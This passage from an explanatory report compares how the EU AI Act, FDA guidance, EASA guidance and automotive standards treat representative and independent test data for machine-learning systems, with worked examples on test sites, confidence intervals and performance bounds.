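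European standards are supposed to provide more detail. Two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them in a joint committee, JTC 21. A company that follows a standard the Commission has formally accepted can presume that it meets the matching part of the Act, so the standards may largely settle what "sufficiently representative" means in practice. Their slow progress was one reason for the postponement. Davenport (2025), who convenes one of the committee's working groups, quotes the same phrase from the original Act in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, so the amendment did not make it more precise.

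### Medical devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) goes into much more detail, but it is a draft of non-binding guidance, in which "should" means that something is recommended but not required. Manufacturers still have a good reason to follow it, since they need the FDA's permission to sell a device and would otherwise have to persuade its reviewers that another approach is as good. A related statute does require manufacturers to submit a plan for recruiting a diverse group of participants for studies of certain devices.

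The FDA did not publish the final version in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had placed it on the agency's second-priority list. On 2 October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was now a top priority for the next 12 months.

The FDA's draft guidance warns that a model can rely on shortcuts, as the pneumonia networks did, for example on a ruler that appears in every image of a melanoma. The FDA therefore recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital and equipment. It also asks manufacturers to finalize their test plan and success criteria before the study, and not to adjust the model in response to the results.

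Software that rejects poor images before they reach the network can make accuracy look higher if it also rejects images that are difficult rather than poor. The FDA also suggests a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected image as an error. Suppose two skin-disease apps each receive 1,000 photographs. App A rejects 200 and gets 760 of the other 800 right, or 95%. App B rejects 50 and gets 855 of the other 950 right, or 90%. Under the worst-case calculation, app A scores 76% and app B scores 85.5%.

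Manufacturers may use artificial data if they explain how they made the data and why the data suit the purpose. This condition is sensible because many generated images are invalid or wrongly labelled.

The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published ten principles for good machine learning practice in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted its own version in January 2025. Both versions are non-binding. They call for data that represent the intended patients and test data that are independent of the training data. They list patients, data acquisition and sites as possible sources of dependence, so removing duplicate images is not enough to make the test data independent.

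Officials sometimes describe these expectations more firmly than the documents do. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's device director, Michelle Tarver, said AI algorithms "are required" to be trained on data that reflect the intended population and "should be" validated in that population.

### What a manufacturer has to show about test sites

The FDA's general requirement is that test data represent the patients for whom the device is meant. Its draft guidance applies this to test sites with three recommendations. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, a single site is generally not enough, and at least three geographically diverse American sites "may be appropriate".

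Suppose a company has trained a pneumonia detector at hospitals A and B and wants to test it at hospitals C, D and E. Its application should name all five hospitals, give the dates when the data were collected, and describe how the company kept the test data from the developers. It should also describe the patients and scanners, and explain why they are typical of the places where doctors will use the product. If some of the data come from abroad, the company should compare those patients and their treatment with patients and treatment in the United States.

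The company also has to choose a success criterion in advance. For example, the detector might pass if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is above 80%.

| Hospital | Patients with pneumonia | Detected | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 39 | 97.5% | 87% to 99.6% |
| D | 40 | 39 | 97.5% | 87% to 99.6% |
| E | 40 | 30 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
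| All | 120 | 108 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

The detector passes, even though it missed a quarter of the cases at hospital E. The FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients from each subgroup. It asks for enough to draw firm conclusions about a subgroup only if the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. The separate results reveal the problem, but a reviewer still has to decide whether to ask for more data, accept a warning on the label, or refuse the application. According to the draft, disclosing a significant risk may not be enough to control it.

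The intervals assume one image per patient. If the 120 images came from 60 patients, the company would have to allow for the similarity between images of the same person, which would normally widen the intervals.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. In it, EASA asks applicants to define the operational domain by listing its parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them, and to have experts review the list. Applicants must then check that the training, validation and test data are complete and representative with respect to that domain.

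The guidance suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into cells and counting the data points in each, as the German Aerospace Center's collision-avoidance study did. But the applicant decides how fine the cells should be. EASA says that the assessment has to be "case-by-case" and usually needs extensive expert judgement, partly because reliable information about how often conditions occur is hard to get. The *MLEAP final deliverable*, from a research project that EASA commissioned, proposes a grid to help applicants choose among the available methods.

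To be representative, the data should be sampled independently from the domain "according to the right distribution". Statistical tests can compare simple quantities, such as altitude or time of day, with a target. They work less well for images, because nobody can list every possible background. EASA wants applicants to choose the method and its requirements first, so that they do not pick whichever test their data happen to pass.

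The rules on independence are stricter. In safety-related uses, the test set may not share any data point with the training or validation data. Ideally, the test set should consist of real data, with artificial data for conditions such as the edge of an aircraft's flight limits. If a test reveals a weakness and the developers change the training data in response, they may need a new test set. This rule addresses Hamlet and Taylor's complaint about release tests built from old debugging tests. The applicant must also test the system on edge cases, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs.

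EASA does ask for one number, a limit on how much worse the network could perform in use than in development. A classic limit of this kind depends on the number of training examples N and on a measure of the network's flexibility d, called the VC dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is less than

√((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N).

If d is 1 million and N is 10 million, the limit is about 0.55, so the error rate in use could be 55 percentage points higher than in training. EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for large networks and mentions using a large test set instead. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for n independent test inputs, which is about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 inputs at 95% confidence. But this limit holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, so it cannot replace the judgement of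 whether the test data are representative.

Rulemaking has started but is not finished. A September conference paper by EASA (2026) lists a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI and a June 2026 proposal for Issue 03 of the guidance. The November proposal is meant to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation, where they apply through the sector's own rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as a general framework that a further proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to each area of aviation. The proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to more advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present. EASA opened it for ten weeks of comments.

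### Road vehicles

Three standards for cars cover mostly the same topics. All three are voluntary, although a carmaker can require them in its supplier contracts.

ISO 21448, the standard behind SMIRK's safety argument, covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera system misreads a shadow. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios directly and search for unknown ones, for example by driving in varied conditions. They set their own criterion for acceptable risk and work out how much testing would show that they meet it.

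ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, requires AI developers to specify what their data sets must contain and to analyse how flaws in the data could lead to harm. The properties to consider include completeness, representativeness and independence.

UL 4600, an American standard written mainly by Koopman for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its operational domain. The standard lists many topics the argument must cover, including the data used for machine learning, but it does not set a pass mark or prescribe a particular road test.

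Regulators can also set requirements for a single company. For example, California's condition for Waymo's return to the freeways is binding but has no published number.

### The texts compared

| Text | Binding | Written domain | Independent test data | Results by subgroup or condition | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Intended purpose and setting | Yes, by its definition of test data | For specific groups, where appropriate | Developer sets it in advance |
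| FDA draft | No | Intended use and patients | Yes, generally from other sites | Yes, in detail | Developer sets it in advance; three sites suggested |
| Good machine learning practice | No | Intended patients | Yes, including patients and sites | Important subgroups | None |
| EASA, Issue 02 | No | Yes, with parameters and ranges | Yes, with no shared data points | Tests across the domain and at its edges | Applicant sets it |
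| ISO 21448 | No | Yes | Deals mainly with scenarios, not data sets | By scenario | Developer sets it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Yes | Yes | Data requirements for relevant conditions | Developer sets it |
| UL 4600 | No | Yes | Part of the safety case | Argument covers the whole domain | Developer sets it |

All the texts call for developers to document where and for whom a system is meant to work, and almost all call for independent test data. They differ more on whether results should be reported separately, and the FDA's draft is the clearest on this. The only binding law in the table is one of the vaguest texts, so for now the strictest guidance on test data is voluntary.

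### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

With a fixed number, a company knows in advance what it has to achieve, competing products face the same test, and an outsider can check the result. A small authority with few AI specialists can also apply a number more easily than it can assess a long technical argument. Without a fixed number, a company may choose an easy target, and choosing it before the test only prevents the company from changing it afterwards.

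Companies can meet a numerical requirement without achieving its purpose. Suppose a regulator required test data to cover 95% of the operational domain. In the collision-avoidance studies, the same data filled every range of one variable but only 2.6% of the remaining combinations of variables. A company would naturally report the first figure. The regulator could prevent this by specifying which ranges and combinations the data must cover, but it would need a separate list for every kind of product and would have to revise the lists as people discovered new factors. A rule requiring data from three hospitals would have a similar weakness, because all three might use the same scanner.

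Case-by-case judgement can also match the evidence required to the risk. EASA argues that the effort should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. A tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on it without such checks. A single accuracy threshold would be too strict for the first case or too lax for the second. Judgement also leaves room to acknowledge uncertainty about how often rare conditions occur, which a required percentage would tend to conceal.

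But the quality of a judgement depends on who makes it, and two assessors may reach different conclusions from the same file. EASA acknowledges part of this problem in its conference paper, where it asks what expertise, documents and test evidence an authority needs. Most of the public summaries in Lin and colleagues' survey omit even the number of test sites, so nobody outside the FDA can tell whether its reviewers treat similar products alike.

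Regulators have a stronger case for setting a fixed number of tests than for setting fixed levels of coverage or accuracy. A regulator could require at least 299 independent tests of every input type in which a failure could kill someone, the minimum given earlier for a 1% bound on the failure rate. It could also require companies to publish the list of types, with the number of tests and failures for each. Experts would still have to judge whether the list was complete and how many failures were acceptable. A company could keep its list short to save money, but its competitors, customers and critics could see what was missing from the published list.
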